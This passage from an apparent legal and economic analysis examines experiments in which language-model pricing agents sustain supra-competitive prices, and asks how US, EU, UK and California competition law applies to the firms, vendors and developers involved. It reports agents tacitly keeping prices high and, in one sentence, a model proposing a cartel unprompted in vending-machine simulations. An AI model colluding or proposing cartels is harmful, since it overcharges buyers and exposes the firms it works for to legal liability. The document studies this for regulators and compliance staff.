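This protection may not last, because it lowers the sellers' profits. If the second seller bought the missing price data and the pair then behaved like two equally informed agents, each would earn nearly 33. Keppo and colleagues give the example of the data company NielsenIQ, which sells more detailed price data to premium clients. A shop could upgrade its subscription for ordinary business reasons and end up in a more collusive market.

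Unequal model size did little except make the agents slower to settle. A large agent and a smaller one, with 14 billion parameters, took 458 periods, compared with 195 for two large agents. The large agent held a steady price early on, and the smaller one gradually came to follow it. However, both models come from the same DeepSeek family, so this result is weak evidence about sellers whose models come from different developers. In Lee's markets, where each of the four sellers used a different developer's model, almost none of the extra profit remained.

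The results for Q-learning agents are harder to interpret. Keppo and colleagues conclude that these agents prevent collusion because they can't read the language model's signals. But their test for collusion requires the two prices to stay close together, so an agent that keeps jumping between prices will fail it however high those prices are. The low recorded prices are better evidence, but each is only the lower of the two prices at the end of a run.

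The results for GPT-5-mini are less reassuring. In a patient pair, making one agent short-sighted lowered the average price from 2.31 to 2.00, and hiding the rival's prices from one agent lowered it to 2.09. Keppo and colleagues count both reductions as weaker collusion, but both prices are still above the monopoly price of 1.925. If both sellers charged 2.00, each would earn about 33.3, almost as much as in a perfect cartel and far more than at 2.31. The difference in patience therefore mainly corrected overpricing that had reduced the sellers' own profits.

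Fish and colleagues, by contrast, report that prices in their markets stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when buyers preferred one seller's product, and when the two agents differed. The two teams disagree less than it seems, because Keppo and colleagues also found prices above the Nash level in almost every mixed market. Differences between sellers therefore usually shrink the overcharge without removing it.

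### Features of real markets that help collusion

Real markets can also make collusion easier than it is in the laboratory, for example because sellers often react faster. In the test market, cutting from the monopoly price earns a seller an extra 7.4 in the period before its rival responds. If a period represents a day but the rival's software responds within an hour, the gain shrinks to about 0.3, which leaves almost no reason to cut.

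Public price data can also help sellers collude. Germany introduced real-time reporting of petrol prices partly because its authorities worried about tacit collusion and hoped drivers would use the data to find cheaper stations. But the same data lets a station's software detect a competitor's price cut immediately. A vendor that draws data from several competitors can also coordinate their prices, as plaintiffs in US lawsuits allege the rent-setting software company RealPage did.

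Differences between sellers don't always help buyers either. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that all firms' prices can rise if just one firm adopts better pricing technology. A shop that changes its prices once a week gains little from a cut if it knows its rival's software will respond within minutes. Customers pay more, but this isn't collusion in the economist's sense because neither shop needs to punish the other for past behaviour.

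The petrol study counts against this mechanism, at least in that market, because margins didn't rise when only some of the local stations had adopted. But Bichler and colleagues found that language models could keep prices up against simple programs that always undercut. The model set a high price, the simple program settled just below it, and both stayed well above cost. Many shops already use rules like "stay 1 per cent below the cheapest competitor", so a single language-model agent might raise prices in a market where nobody else uses one.

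The experiments are therefore a reasonable warning for markets with few sellers, visible prices and frequent price changes, such as petrol stations and some airline routes, but their exact figures shouldn't be applied there. In the test market, costs don't change, staff don't override the software, and most sellers face no threat from new competitors. Cost changes, staff overrides and new competitors could each stop sellers from sustaining high prices, but no field study yet shows how often they do.

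### What an observer would need

An outsider who sees two shops charging \$1.80 can't tell whether they are colluding without knowing the competitive price. Outsiders can estimate that price for petrol, because wholesale prices are public and make up most of the cost. For most other products, only the deploying firm knows its costs and how many units it sells at each price.

The observer would also need to know which sellers use an agent, when they started, and which model it runs on. Assad and colleagues had to infer this from price patterns. The same method may work badly for language models, because a shop that switches from older pricing software to a language model might change its prices no more often than before. The vendor has its customer list and the deploying firm has its contract, so either could supply the date.

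Model updates could serve as a natural experiment. When a developer replaces a model that many sellers use, their agents all change at about the same time, for reasons unrelated to any local market. If margins rose after the update in markets where several sellers use the model, but not in markets where the only seller uses it, that would be evidence of weaker competition. The developer knows when each account switched to the new version, but it usually doesn't know which accounts compete with each other. A vendor that serves one industry probably does.

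Investigators could also test a language model in a way that is impossible with a human price-setter. They could take the prompt from a past period, lower the competitor's price in it, and ask the same model for a new price, much as Fish and colleagues reset their runs. Repeating this many times would show how the agent reacts to undercutting, without disturbing a real market. The test requires the original prompts, which the vendor or deploying firm would have to keep, and the original model, which the developer may have retired by the time anyone investigates. A mild reaction wouldn't rule out collusive pricing, since agents in several experiments kept prices high while rarely punishing competitors.

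A large chain could also hide competitors' prices from its agent in a random selection of its shops. If those shops then charged less than others with similar costs and customers, the agent's use of rivals' prices was probably keeping prices up. Only the deploying firm can authorise such a trial, and it could lose the extra profit if the trial reveals this effect. A vendor with many customers in one market can see the most about prices, costs and instructions, but its income depends on those customers. To investigate independently, a competition authority would need sales records and prompts from the firms or their vendor, and access to the old model from the developer.

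## What competition law asks of the firm that deploys the agent

A firm breaks competition law through its pricing agent only if the agent's conduct counts as the firm's own, which lawyers call attribution, and the law prohibits that conduct. A firm can be fully responsible for an agent that has done nothing illegal, just as it is responsible for an employee who lawfully sets a high price. Regulators' recent strong statements about attribution therefore do not mean that a firm is liable whenever its agent keeps prices high.

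### Answering for the agent

In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) told businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it. That guidance concerns the fair treatment of customers, with examples such as refunds and marketing, but the CMA takes a similar position on competition law. In 2024 it warned firms that not knowing what a pricing algorithm is doing is "no excuse", according to Bristows' *Is your use of pricing algorithms putting you at risk*.

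The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) contain the clearest official statement about collusion. Article 101 bans agreements and other coordination that restrict competition in the EU. The Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under a firm's "direction or control", and holds the firm liable even if an algorithm informed its actions. The guidelines bind the Commission but not the EU's courts.

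Comparing the agent to a consultant sets a less strict standard than it may seem, because a firm is not always liable for a consultant's collusion. In *VM Remonts* (2016), a consultant had helped three companies prepare competing bids to supply food to schools. The EU's Court of Justice held that a firm is liable for collusion by a service provider that works under its direction or control. If the provider is independent, the firm is liable only if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or could reasonably have foreseen the plan and accepted the risk.

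A shop that builds its own agent clearly controls it. But a shop using a vendor's agent, with a system prompt the shop can't read, could argue that the vendor is independent and that the shop never foresaw any collusion. That argument weakens as experiments on such collusion become better known, and the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) already describes the work of Fish and colleagues to businesses.

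Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, gave the department's view in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. Intent, Glad said, "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system", and a company that answers "The model did it" should expect more questions. Glad stressed that the speech was not an attempt to make law. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* points out that the courts have not tested the use of criminal law against pricing algorithms.

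Glad was more specific about compliance programmes. Under guidance from November 2024, prosecutors ask whether a company's risk assessment covers AI and pricing software, whether compliance staff take part in deploying new tools, and what the company does to reduce the risk. Glad added that someone at the company has to understand how its pricing technology works. An AI review that covers privacy and bias but not coordination with competitors is inadequate. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports shorter advice from September that firms should know "what data go in, where the outputs go", and whether anyone is pooling competitors' non-public information.

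Two sellers in the test market would pass this check because they exchange no confidential data. Even a conscientious compliance officer would have nothing to report while buyers paid 1.80. The check tests for an exchange between competitors because US law requires an agreement to establish illegal collusion.

### The agreement requirement in US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, all of which require at least two parties. In *Monsanto* (1984), which Glad cites, the Supreme Court required evidence of a common understanding or a "meeting of minds".

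Parallel conduct, in which rivals' prices or other decisions move together, doesn't prove that the rivals had an understanding with each other. In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), several film distributors had each refused to supply their newest films to a suburban cinema in Baltimore. The Supreme Court held that the matching refusals did not by themselves establish a conspiracy, since each distributor could have had its own commercial reasons.

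Plaintiffs therefore need what courts call plus factors, which are facts that make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. Common examples are a motive to conspire, communication between the firms, and conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same. Since *Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to include such facts in the complaint. A judge will dismiss a complaint that describes parallel conduct and merely asserts an agreement. This makes it hard to sue over a pricing agent suspected of collusion, because plaintiffs usually get access to a firm's prompts and logs only after the judge lets the case proceed.

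In a current case, guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels allege that competing hotels gave current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to a shared pricing platform, Cendyn's Rainmaker, and that each hotel understood its competitors were doing the same. According to PYMNTS, the guests also allege that the hotels followed the software's recommendations about 90 per cent of the time. The trial judge dismissed the complaint, partly because it did not allege that the software pooled the hotels' data (Holland & Knight, 2026).

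In July 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reversed that decision. According to MLex's *Atlantic City hotel operators must face US antitrust case, appeals court rules* (2026), the court accepted that a hotel can have its own reasons for using pricing software, but thought a firm rarely has a legitimate reason to give competitors access to its data. The claim survived even though the hotels had kept the final say over their prices.

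No federal appeals court had previously let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). In 2025, in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a similar complaint about Las Vegas hotels. The two decisions conflict less than it seems, because by the time of the appeal the Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped their claim of an agreement among the hotels and were challenging only the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn.

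The Third Circuit's opinion in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* is precedential, so federal trial courts in New Jersey have to follow it. The guests still have to prove their allegations. Glad pointed out in September that prosecutors in a criminal case would have to prove an agreement beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Concerted practices in the EU and the UK

Article 101 covers both agreements and concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition, without reaching an agreement. UK law has the same concept. To prove a concerted practice, an authority has to show that the firms concerted with each other, that they then acted on the market, and that the contact influenced what they did.

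The last step is usually easy, because the Court of Justice presumes that a firm that stays in the market takes account of what it has learned from its competitors. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), Dutch mobile operators had met once and discussed the commissions they paid to dealers, and the Court held that even a single meeting could be enough for the presumption to apply.

A concerted practice requires some contact between competitors. The Commission accepts that firms may adapt "intelligently to the existing or anticipated conduct of their competitors". But they may not make direct or indirect contact that influences a competitor's conduct or reveals their own plans, where this distorts normal competition. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court held that parallel prices do not prove a concerted practice unless concertation is the only plausible explanation for them.

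Contact can also come through software. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian booking platform sent travel agencies a message about a cap on their online discounts and then built the cap into its system. An agency that knew of the message and did not object could be liable, but sending the message did not by itself prove that a particular agency knew of it.

A posted price reaches competitors too, but the Commission treats it differently. It cites petrol stations advertising their current prices as a typical example of public disclosure that helps consumers, even though nearby stations can read the same signs. It is more suspicious of announcements about future prices, because they don't commit the seller to anything and may reveal its intentions to competitors. An agent that only posts prices at which customers can buy immediately is therefore much safer legally than one that also publishes intended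 prices for next month.

### A prompt that asks for coordination

Under settled law, a firm acts illegally if it agrees with competitors to keep prices high and tells its agent to coordinate with them. In 2016, the CMA found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement. It describes such conduct as "unambiguously illegal". *Topkins*, a US case against a poster seller, ended in a plea deal in 2015.

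The position is different if one firm wrote the prompt alone. Its competitor has never seen the prompt, so the firm has not even invited it to collude. If the competitor happened to write the same sentence, both firms would be hoping for collusion, but they still would not have an agreement. The prompt would still be damaging evidence if a plaintiff could show some contact between the firms. The plaintiff would use it to prove motive, and a court would be less likely to believe an innocent explanation for the contact.

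A prompt that recommends cooperation may not raise profit. The Mila and IBM researchers' small DeepSeek agents made less profit with such a prompt than with one that asked only for long-run profit. An investigator who compared the two prompts would naturally suspect the one that recommended cooperation, even though it was less profitable.

Agents that can send messages can create an agreement without such a prompt. In the vending-machine simulations, Claude Fable 5 proposed a cartel without being told to. If a real competitor accepted such a proposal, the two firms would have an agreement in words, and on the Commission's view of control both would be responsible for it. Glad cites two legal scholars, Asil and Wollmann, who conclude that criminal liability is probable if an AI tool communicates with a competitor's pricing manager. It is less clear how a US court would rule if both sides were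 agents and no human had read the messages, because the court would have to decide whether two programs can reach a meeting of minds on behalf of their firms.

Ignoring a proposal is also risky in the EU. The Commission presumes that a firm that receives a competitor's pricing plans will take them into account, unless it publicly distances itself or reports the contact to the authorities. A clear reply that the firm doesn't want such information counts as distancing. An agent that reads a rival's email and deletes it without acting on it may therefore leave its firm subject to the presumption. Under *Eturas*, a firm can rebut the presumption by proving that it never received or read the message. It is unclear whether this defence is available when only the agent has read it.

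### A neutral prompt and a high price

Suppose two shops each tell their pricing agent to maximise long-run profit and let it read the other shop's posted prices. The agents settle at 1.80, well above the Nash price. Each shop is responsible for its agent's prices, but neither has communicated with the other, so there is no agreement under US law or concerted practice under European law. *Agentic AI* (Prompers, Ford and colleagues, 2026) confirms the general rule that purely parallel conduct is not itself unlawful.

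If a patient seller expects its rival to retaliate against a price cut, leaving its price high is in its own interest. A plaintiff might argue that the seller acted against its interest by passing up the immediate gain from a cut, and that this suggests an agreement. But the expected retaliation explains the choice without an agreement, so the choice is not a plus factor.

A firm accused of a concerted practice could even cite the experiments by Fish and colleagues in its defence. The test in *Wood Pulp* is whether concertation is the only plausible explanation for high prices, and the firm could use the results to show that it is not.

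The table compares such a pair of shops with the Atlantic City hotels. The shops' figures come from the GPT-4 experiments with prompt P1.

| | Hotels, as the guests allege | Two shops with GPT-4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Data about competitors | Current non-public prices and occupancy | Posted prices |
| What each firm understands | Its competitors give their data to the same platform | It may not know that its competitor uses an agent |
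| How often the firm charges the software's price | About 90 per cent of the time | Every time, unless a person can overrule the agent |
| How prices move | In step | A competitor's ten-cent cut leads to a cut of about one cent |

The shops depend on their software even more than the hotels do. This matters little in law, because the case against the hotels is based on the exchange of data and what each hotel understood about it.

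The law is less settled when both shops use the same model. The CMA advises firms to be careful with an algorithm that a competitor also uses, mainly because it may draw on the competitor's confidential information. The Commission goes further when firms put a pricing rule into a shared tool. A rule to charge 5 per cent more than the lowest price on a platform, for example, is likely to infringe Article 101 even if the firms never explicitly agreed to align their prices. But with a language model, neither shop has chosen a pricing rule such as "stay at 1.80", and the developer probably hasn't either. State law may also be stricter than the Sherman Act, as California's AB 325 is for shared pricing algorithms.

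Glad also said that a model could carry data between competitors. Most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, according to Glad, so if two firms put confidential data into the same model, and each knows that the other does so, the model could become the hub of a conspiracy. A deploying firm can check whether its contract allows such training.

This route would probably be too slow to coordinate daily prices, because a competitor would see the effect only after the developer had trained and released a new model. The Commission treats information as historical once it is several times older than the usual pricing cycle. For a shop that reprices daily, last season's prices would easily count as historical. Its costs or general pricing strategy could stay useful to a competitor for much longer.

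The UK has another way to deal with high prices that involve no infringement. In a market investigation, the CMA may be able to remedy coordination without establishing that the firms reached any understanding, tacit or explicit. These remedies address future conduct and do not punish the firms for past prices, so they are better suited to two shops that have each acted in good faith. However, the shops keep the profit they have already made.

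### A firm that finds out and does nothing

Suppose one of the shops commissions a test and learns that its agent keeps prices high because it predicts the competitor will retaliate against any cut. The shop leaves the agent running because it likes the profit.

Under section 1, intent matters only once there is an agreement. Glad said that intent depends on "what you knew and what you did with what you knew", but a firm's knowledge of its own agent doesn't create an agreement with anybody else. US lawyers have long called it conscious parallelism when rivals knowingly follow each other's prices, and it is still lawful on its own. A firm is therefore equally free to keep such a strategy whether its agent or a manager with a spreadsheet worked it out.

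In its consumer guidance, the CMA tells businesses to act quickly when they realise that an agent is producing outcomes that break or might break the law. A deploying firm could sensibly apply the same principle to competition law, but it would be a mistake to count a high price reached without contact between competitors as such an outcome.

If the firm discovers that the agent has been exchanging messages with a competitor, or that the vendor feeds competitors' confidential data into its recommendations, it can no longer say that it didn't foresee the exchange. Continuing to use the agent then looks like accepting the risk under *VM Remonts*. The firm also has reason to report quickly, because the US leniency programme protects only the first company to report a cartel. The CMA has extended its own leniency policy to exchanges of sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Employees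 also have an incentive to report. The Justice Department paid its first whistleblower reward, of \$1 million, in January 2026, and the CMA offers up to £250,000. Glad observed that engineers, data scientists and account managers may all know how a pricing tool works, so such an exchange is harder to keep secret than an old-fashioned cartel.

Telling others about the discovery is also legally risky. If the owner says at a trade conference that the shop's agent will match any competitor who stops discounting, the owner has revealed future pricing plans to competitors. The Commission could treat that statement as part of a concerted practice even if the owner made it in public.

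US law is also uncertain because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair methods of competition under a different statute, which does not require an agreement. It tried this against makers of lead additives for petrol, who gave customers advance notice of price rises and used similar contract terms that made price competition less likely. In 1984, a federal appeals court overturned the FTC's order in the *Ethyl* case. The court required evidence that the firms had an anticompetitive purpose or lacked an independent business reason for their conduct.

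A shop that keeps an agent specifically because it discourages price cuts is closer to that description than one that never investigated. The shop could reply that earning a profit is an independent business reason, and it isn't obvious that the FTC would win. The uncertainty may also discourage the testing that Jain and Kiran recommend, because a firm that tests its agent, finds a problem and does nothing has created a document that could later be used against it, a risk it could have avoided by never testing.

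### What a compliance instruction is worth as evidence

The CMA advises firms that use language models for pricing to consider "explicit anti-collusion constraints". A firm that prompts its agent not to collude can therefore show that it followed official advice, but this is not a defence if the agent goes on to make an illegal agreement.

The closest US precedent involves a human agent. In *Hilton Hotels* (1972), managers at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, had twice told their purchasing agent to stay out of a boycott of certain suppliers. The agent threatened one of the suppliers anyway, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction under the Sherman Act. If courts treat a language model like an employee, a system prompt that forbids collusion will not protect the firm from liability.

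Good intentions are no defence either. Glad described the Sherman Act as a general intent crime, so prosecutors must prove that the conduct was intentional but not that the defendant knew it was criminal. A company that followed its lawyers' advice can still be guilty, though consulting them in good faith beforehand can affect whether the department brings charges. A serious compliance instruction might too. In Europe, Prompers and colleagues expect authorities to ask whether a firm could have predicted or prevented its algorithm's behaviour. An effective compliance programme may help answer that question, but they warn that the Commission would not reduce a fine because of it.

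The instruction is most useful while the existence of an agreement is still in dispute. A hotel accused of joining a conspiracy through shared software could show that it had prompted its agent to disregard competitors' confidential data and price independently. That would be some evidence that the hotel did not share the others' purpose, but it would persuade few people if the hotel had kept sending its own data to the platform every night.

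A court should also ask whether the firm tested the instruction, because the same wording lowered GPT-5.4's prices and raised the small DeepSeek model's. If a firm added the instruction to a prompt and never checked the results, it has good evidence of what it wanted but almost no evidence that it controlled the agent. Glad told companies that compliance must work before any misconduct and cannot be something they prepare for prosecutors afterwards. The CMA likewise suggests stress-testing prompts. Test results with dates and model versions would be much stronger evidence than the instruction alone.

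An instruction can also count against the firm, because it shows that the firm had thought about collusion and makes it harder to claim later that nobody could have foreseen it. Deleting the instruction would look even worse. As Glad pointed out, every change to a pricing system leaves a timestamp, and an investigator who saw prices jump the day after the deletion would conclude that the firm had deleted the instruction to raise prices.

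That conclusion could be wrong, because any firm would remove an instruction that pushed its prices almost down to cost, as Keppo and colleagues' instruction did with GPT-5-mini. A firm that removes such an instruction would be wise to record its reason the same day.

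## When a developer or software vendor can be liable

A model developer or pricing-software vendor can be liable for helping its customers to collude, even though it usually sells nothing in the market where they compete. In the EU it can be liable as a facilitator, and in the US as the centre of a conspiracy. Both kinds of liability depend on illegal collusion between other companies. If two shops' agents keep prices high without any contact between the shops, the developer has not helped a cartel, because there isn't one.

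### A consultancy with nothing to sell in the market

From 1993 to 2000, a Zurich consultancy called AC-Treuhand helped producers of heat stabilisers, additives for plastics, fix prices and divide up customers. It organised and attended their meetings, collected and circulated their sales figures, and offered to mediate when they quarrelled. The European Commission fined it €174,000 for each of two cartels. AC-Treuhand appealed, arguing that it could not have agreed to restrict competition in markets where it did not compete.

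The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015). It found nothing in Article 101 that limits the ban to companies active in the affected market, and reasoned that authorities could otherwise do nothing about a company that actively supported a cartel from outside. The point was open to dispute. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Court's adviser, Advocate General Wahl, had concluded that a mere facilitator with no connection to the market was not liable.

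According to LexBlog, the fines were small because EU law caps a fine at 10 per cent of a company's turnover. The cap for a large model developer would be far higher.

To hold an outside company liable, the Commission must show that the company intended to contribute to the cartel's common aims. It must also show, under the same test as in *VM Remonts*, that the company knew what the members were doing, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. Both were easy to show for AC-Treuhand because the whole purpose of its services was the cartel.

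An AI company would rarely be so closely involved, so a case against one would probably turn on what it knew. DLA Piper's *Can GenAI providers bear antitrust liability under EU law?* (2026) lists four signs of awareness:

- The provider advertises the tool for an anticompetitive use, for example as a way for traders to achieve a large price increase across a market.
- The provider's licence agreements reveal an anticompetitive purpose, such as secret coordination between several competing customers.
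- Someone complains about anticompetitive conduct and the provider does nothing.
- Internal documents show that the provider knew of the risk and failed to act.

DLA Piper suggests that a provider could be liable if it "should reasonably be aware" of collusive use. This standard is looser than the Court's because it doesn't require an intention to contribute. The first two signs would help to prove both knowledge and intention, but an ignored complaint or a memo expressing concern is weaker evidence that the provider wanted its customers to collude.

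A vendor is more likely than a developer to show the first two signs. It sells to one industry, knows that its customers compete, and has a strong incentive to advertise higher margins. A developer sells the same model to hotels, schools and software companies, and its advertising seldom mentions prices.

### The hub, the spokes and the rim

US lawyers describe a conspiracy run through an intermediary as a wheel. The intermediary is the hub, its separate contracts with competing firms are the spokes, and an understanding between those firms is the rim. Without a rim, there are only separate contracts between a supplier and its customers, which is how most software is sold.

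Firms can form a rim, the agreement among competitors in a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, without meeting. In its case against RealPage, the rent-setting software company, the Justice Department argued that each landlord who shared confidential data understood that the others were sharing theirs and that all of them would benefit, according to Steptoe. The vendor can help create that understanding. Steptoe advises firms to consider whether the vendor has told them which competitors use the tool and implied that it works better when more of them use it.

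### RealPage

RealPage is the largest US supplier of software for setting apartment rents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products trained their models and recommended rents using competing landlords' confidential data, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts.

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers the following January. It alleged that RealPage and the landlords had agreed both to share confidential data and to use the software to align their rents. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software. The complaint described "guardrails" that overrode the model and tended to push rents up, and meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategy. According to Steptoe, the department conceded that landlords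 rejected the recommendations for new leases more often than they accepted them. Its theory therefore doesn't depend on landlords usually following the software's recommendations.

RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting anything, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The company denies wrongdoing and maintains that its use of confidential data lowered rents.

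The table lists the main terms of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) beside their closest equivalents for a language-model pricing product. The settlement binds only RealPage, so the equivalents in the right-hand column are analogies.

| What RealPage must do | Equivalent for a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Recommend rents without competing owners' confidential data, with narrow exceptions | Keep competitors' confidential data out of the prompt |
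| Train on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and not from active leases | Fine-tune only on old sales records |
| Never use the same "synthetic curve" for competing owners in one local area | Perhaps avoid giving competing sellers the same built-in pricing behaviour |
| Leave landlords free to reject any recommendation, and offer no reward for accepting | Let sellers overrule the agent |
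| Have landlords set their own limits for automatic acceptance, and limit rent cuts no more tightly than rises | Let sellers set the limits on automatic price changes, and allow cuts as large as rises |

A court-appointed monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years. The 12-month rule reflects the usual length of a US lease, and the department stresses that the right limits depend on the industry. A vendor serving petrol stations might need a much shorter period.

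Renters separately sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. Those cases ended in October 2026 with settlements worth nearly \$360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The judge had earlier dismissed the claim that the arrangement was automatically illegal, but let the renters try to prove that it harmed competition. A group of states is still pressing its own claims against RealPage, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

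The federal settlement leaves RealPage free to use public data. For that reason Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the campaign group American Economic Liberties Project, called the settlement a sham. He told Common Dreams, "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" That is true if the landlords have agreed to fix prices. If they haven't, they are using data that any competing seller would look at. Public data were also all that the agents tested by Fish and colleagues needed to keep prices high.

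### Gibson v. Cendyn

Guests of Las Vegas hotels claimed that the hotels had conspired to charge the prices Cendyn's pricing software recommended, and that each hotel's separate licence with Cendyn unreasonably restrained trade. A Nevada court dismissed each claim in turn (Inside Class Actions, 2025). Only the second claim was still in dispute when the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2025.

The second argument threatens software suppliers more, because their only contracts are often licences with customers. If a licence could itself be the illegal agreement, a plaintiff would not need to prove an agreement among the customers. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument because the guests had not shown "a causal link between the contested agreement and an anticompetitive restraint of trade". Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that competitors' separate decisions to adopt similar pricing tools were not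 enough.

The trial court had relied on the facts that the hotels did not have to accept the software's recommendations and that the software did not pool their confidential data. Both facts would also help a model developer. Critics dispute that the software was harmless. The American Antitrust Institute, which supported the guests, notes that the guests alleged the software used the hotels' non-public pricing information. But software that uses a hotel's private records only to advise that hotel reveals nothing to the others. The Atlantic City guests, by contrast, alleged that competing hotels' data went into a shared platform.

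The Supreme Court declined to hear the Las Vegas case in April 2026, according to Law360's *Richard Gibson, et al., Petitioners v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. The denial leaves the Ninth Circuit's decision in place without endorsing it.

### California's law on common pricing algorithms

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 325 has covered both sellers who use a "common pricing algorithm" and companies that distribute one. *Business and Professions Code section 16729* defines the term as any methodology, including software, that two or more persons use and that uses "competitor data" to recommend, align, stabilise, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. Distribution includes selling, licensing or "providing access to" the algorithm, which would cover a model that customers reach over the internet.

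The statute makes it illegal to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. The ban on coercion doesn't mention a conspiracy, so a vendor could violate it by coercing a single customer. A developer whose model only returns a price has no obvious way to coerce anyone, but a vendor might do so by threatening to cancel the contracts of sellers who overrule the agent.

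AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter from the state's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight to companies in the petrol market, quotes the new rule, under which a plaintiff's allegations must make a conspiracy plausible but don't have to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. More plaintiffs could therefore see a firm's prompts and logs, though they would still need to prove the conspiracy at trial.

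A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal penalty for a company to \$6 million and added civil penalties of up to \$1 million in cases brought by state enforcers, according to Alston & Bird (2025). Other states and cities have focused on rental housing. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, gives New York's law as an example and contrasts it with California's, which covers every industry.

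### One model, two competing shops

RealPage and Cendyn built software specifically for pricing. Suppose instead that two competing shops each rent access to the same general-purpose model. Each writes its own prompt and supplies its own sales records and the other's posted prices. The developer keeps the two accounts separate and doesn't train on data from either. DLA Piper notes that a language model in its standard form has fixed parameters and doesn't pass information between users in real time.

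Based on the wording of AB 325 alone, this model could count as a common pricing algorithm. Both shops use it, the developer provides access to it, and it sets prices using a competitor's data. The bill doesn't define competitor data or limit the term to confidential information.

The RealPage settlement offers some support for treating the model as shared. It bars RealPage from using the same synthetic curve for competing owners in one local area, even though such a curve estimates supply or demand without any landlord's transactions or other non-public data. The Justice Department regards using the same curve in this way as "a meaningful means of pricing alignment". A model's built-in tendencies, such as the opening price that all of Lee's Gemini agents shared, could have a similar effect.

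But the settlement was an agreement with a company accused of designing its software to align rents, and no court decided that sharing a curve is illegal in itself. A general-purpose model also only partly determines the price, which depends on the shop's prompt, data and surrounding software too, as the experiments by Bichler and colleagues showed. Two shops with the same model but different software arguably use different pricing algorithms. This argument is much weaker if both shops buy the same finished agent from a vendor.

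The history of AB 325 also favours the developer. An analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier draft that covered any process, including one derived from machine learning, that set prices by performing the same or a similar function on similar data. Two shops' agents reading the same pair of posted prices would fit that description. Legislators removed the original bill's ban, which, according to SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market*, would have covered any pricing algorithm that several firms in one market used, whether or not they shared data.

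SCOCAblog concludes that the final law doesn't cover Cendyn's Las Vegas software or Yardi's rent-setting software, which a California court found did not share landlords' data with their competitors. One of its reasons is that neither product exchanged confidential data, so neither used "competitor data". That is hard to reconcile with its own observation that the law doesn't distinguish between public and non-public data. Its stronger reason is that without an agreement between the competitors, there is no conspiracy for the algorithm to be part of.

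The developer is protected for the same reason. Even if a judge accepted that the model was a common pricing algorithm, the plaintiff would still need to show a conspiracy or coercion. Two shops that don't know which model the other uses have no agreement with each other, which is the "rim" that a hub-and-spoke conspiracy requires.

That could change without any transfer of data. Suppose a trade association recommends one vendor's agent to all its members because it "avoids price wars", and the vendor tells each new customer how many local competitors have already signed up. A shop that joins after hearing this may understand that its competitors are adopting the agent for the same reason. The vendor would then look much more like a hub, though the developer of the underlying model might know nothing about the arrangement.

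A rule about shared algorithms could also miss part of the problem, since Keppo and colleagues found high prices even when the two sellers used models of different sizes. Chen (2026) notes in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* that some scholars have proposed going further and making the designers of collusive algorithms liable, but Chen prefers direct rules on data use and design.

### Usage policies, contracts and the AI Act

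The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must include the model's acceptable-use policy. DLA Piper expects these policies to exclude anticompetitive uses, such as drafting a cartel agreement or seeking advice on evading an inspection. The documentation requirement doesn't apply to open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk, so the small DeepSeek model that the Mila and IBM researchers tested could be exempt.

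A usage policy that bans price-fixing would give a developer grounds to close the account of a customer who used the model to run a cartel. To cover tacit collusion as well, the policy would have to forbid a lawful result that the customer may not know about.

According to DLA Piper, a developer generally cannot use its contract with a customer to limit or exclude liability under EU competition law. A clause that makes the customer responsible for legal compliance might help the developer in a dispute between the two companies, but it would not stop the Commission from fining the developer as a facilitator.

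Providers of the largest models may have further duties. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by negative effects on society that can spread at scale, and DLA Piper argues that serious breaches of competition law could qualify. These providers might then have to assess the risk of collusion and report serious incidents to the European AI Office, though DLA Piper calls this unsettled. A model default that raised prices in thousands of markets might count as a systemic risk, although overpricing by two shops is unlikely to.

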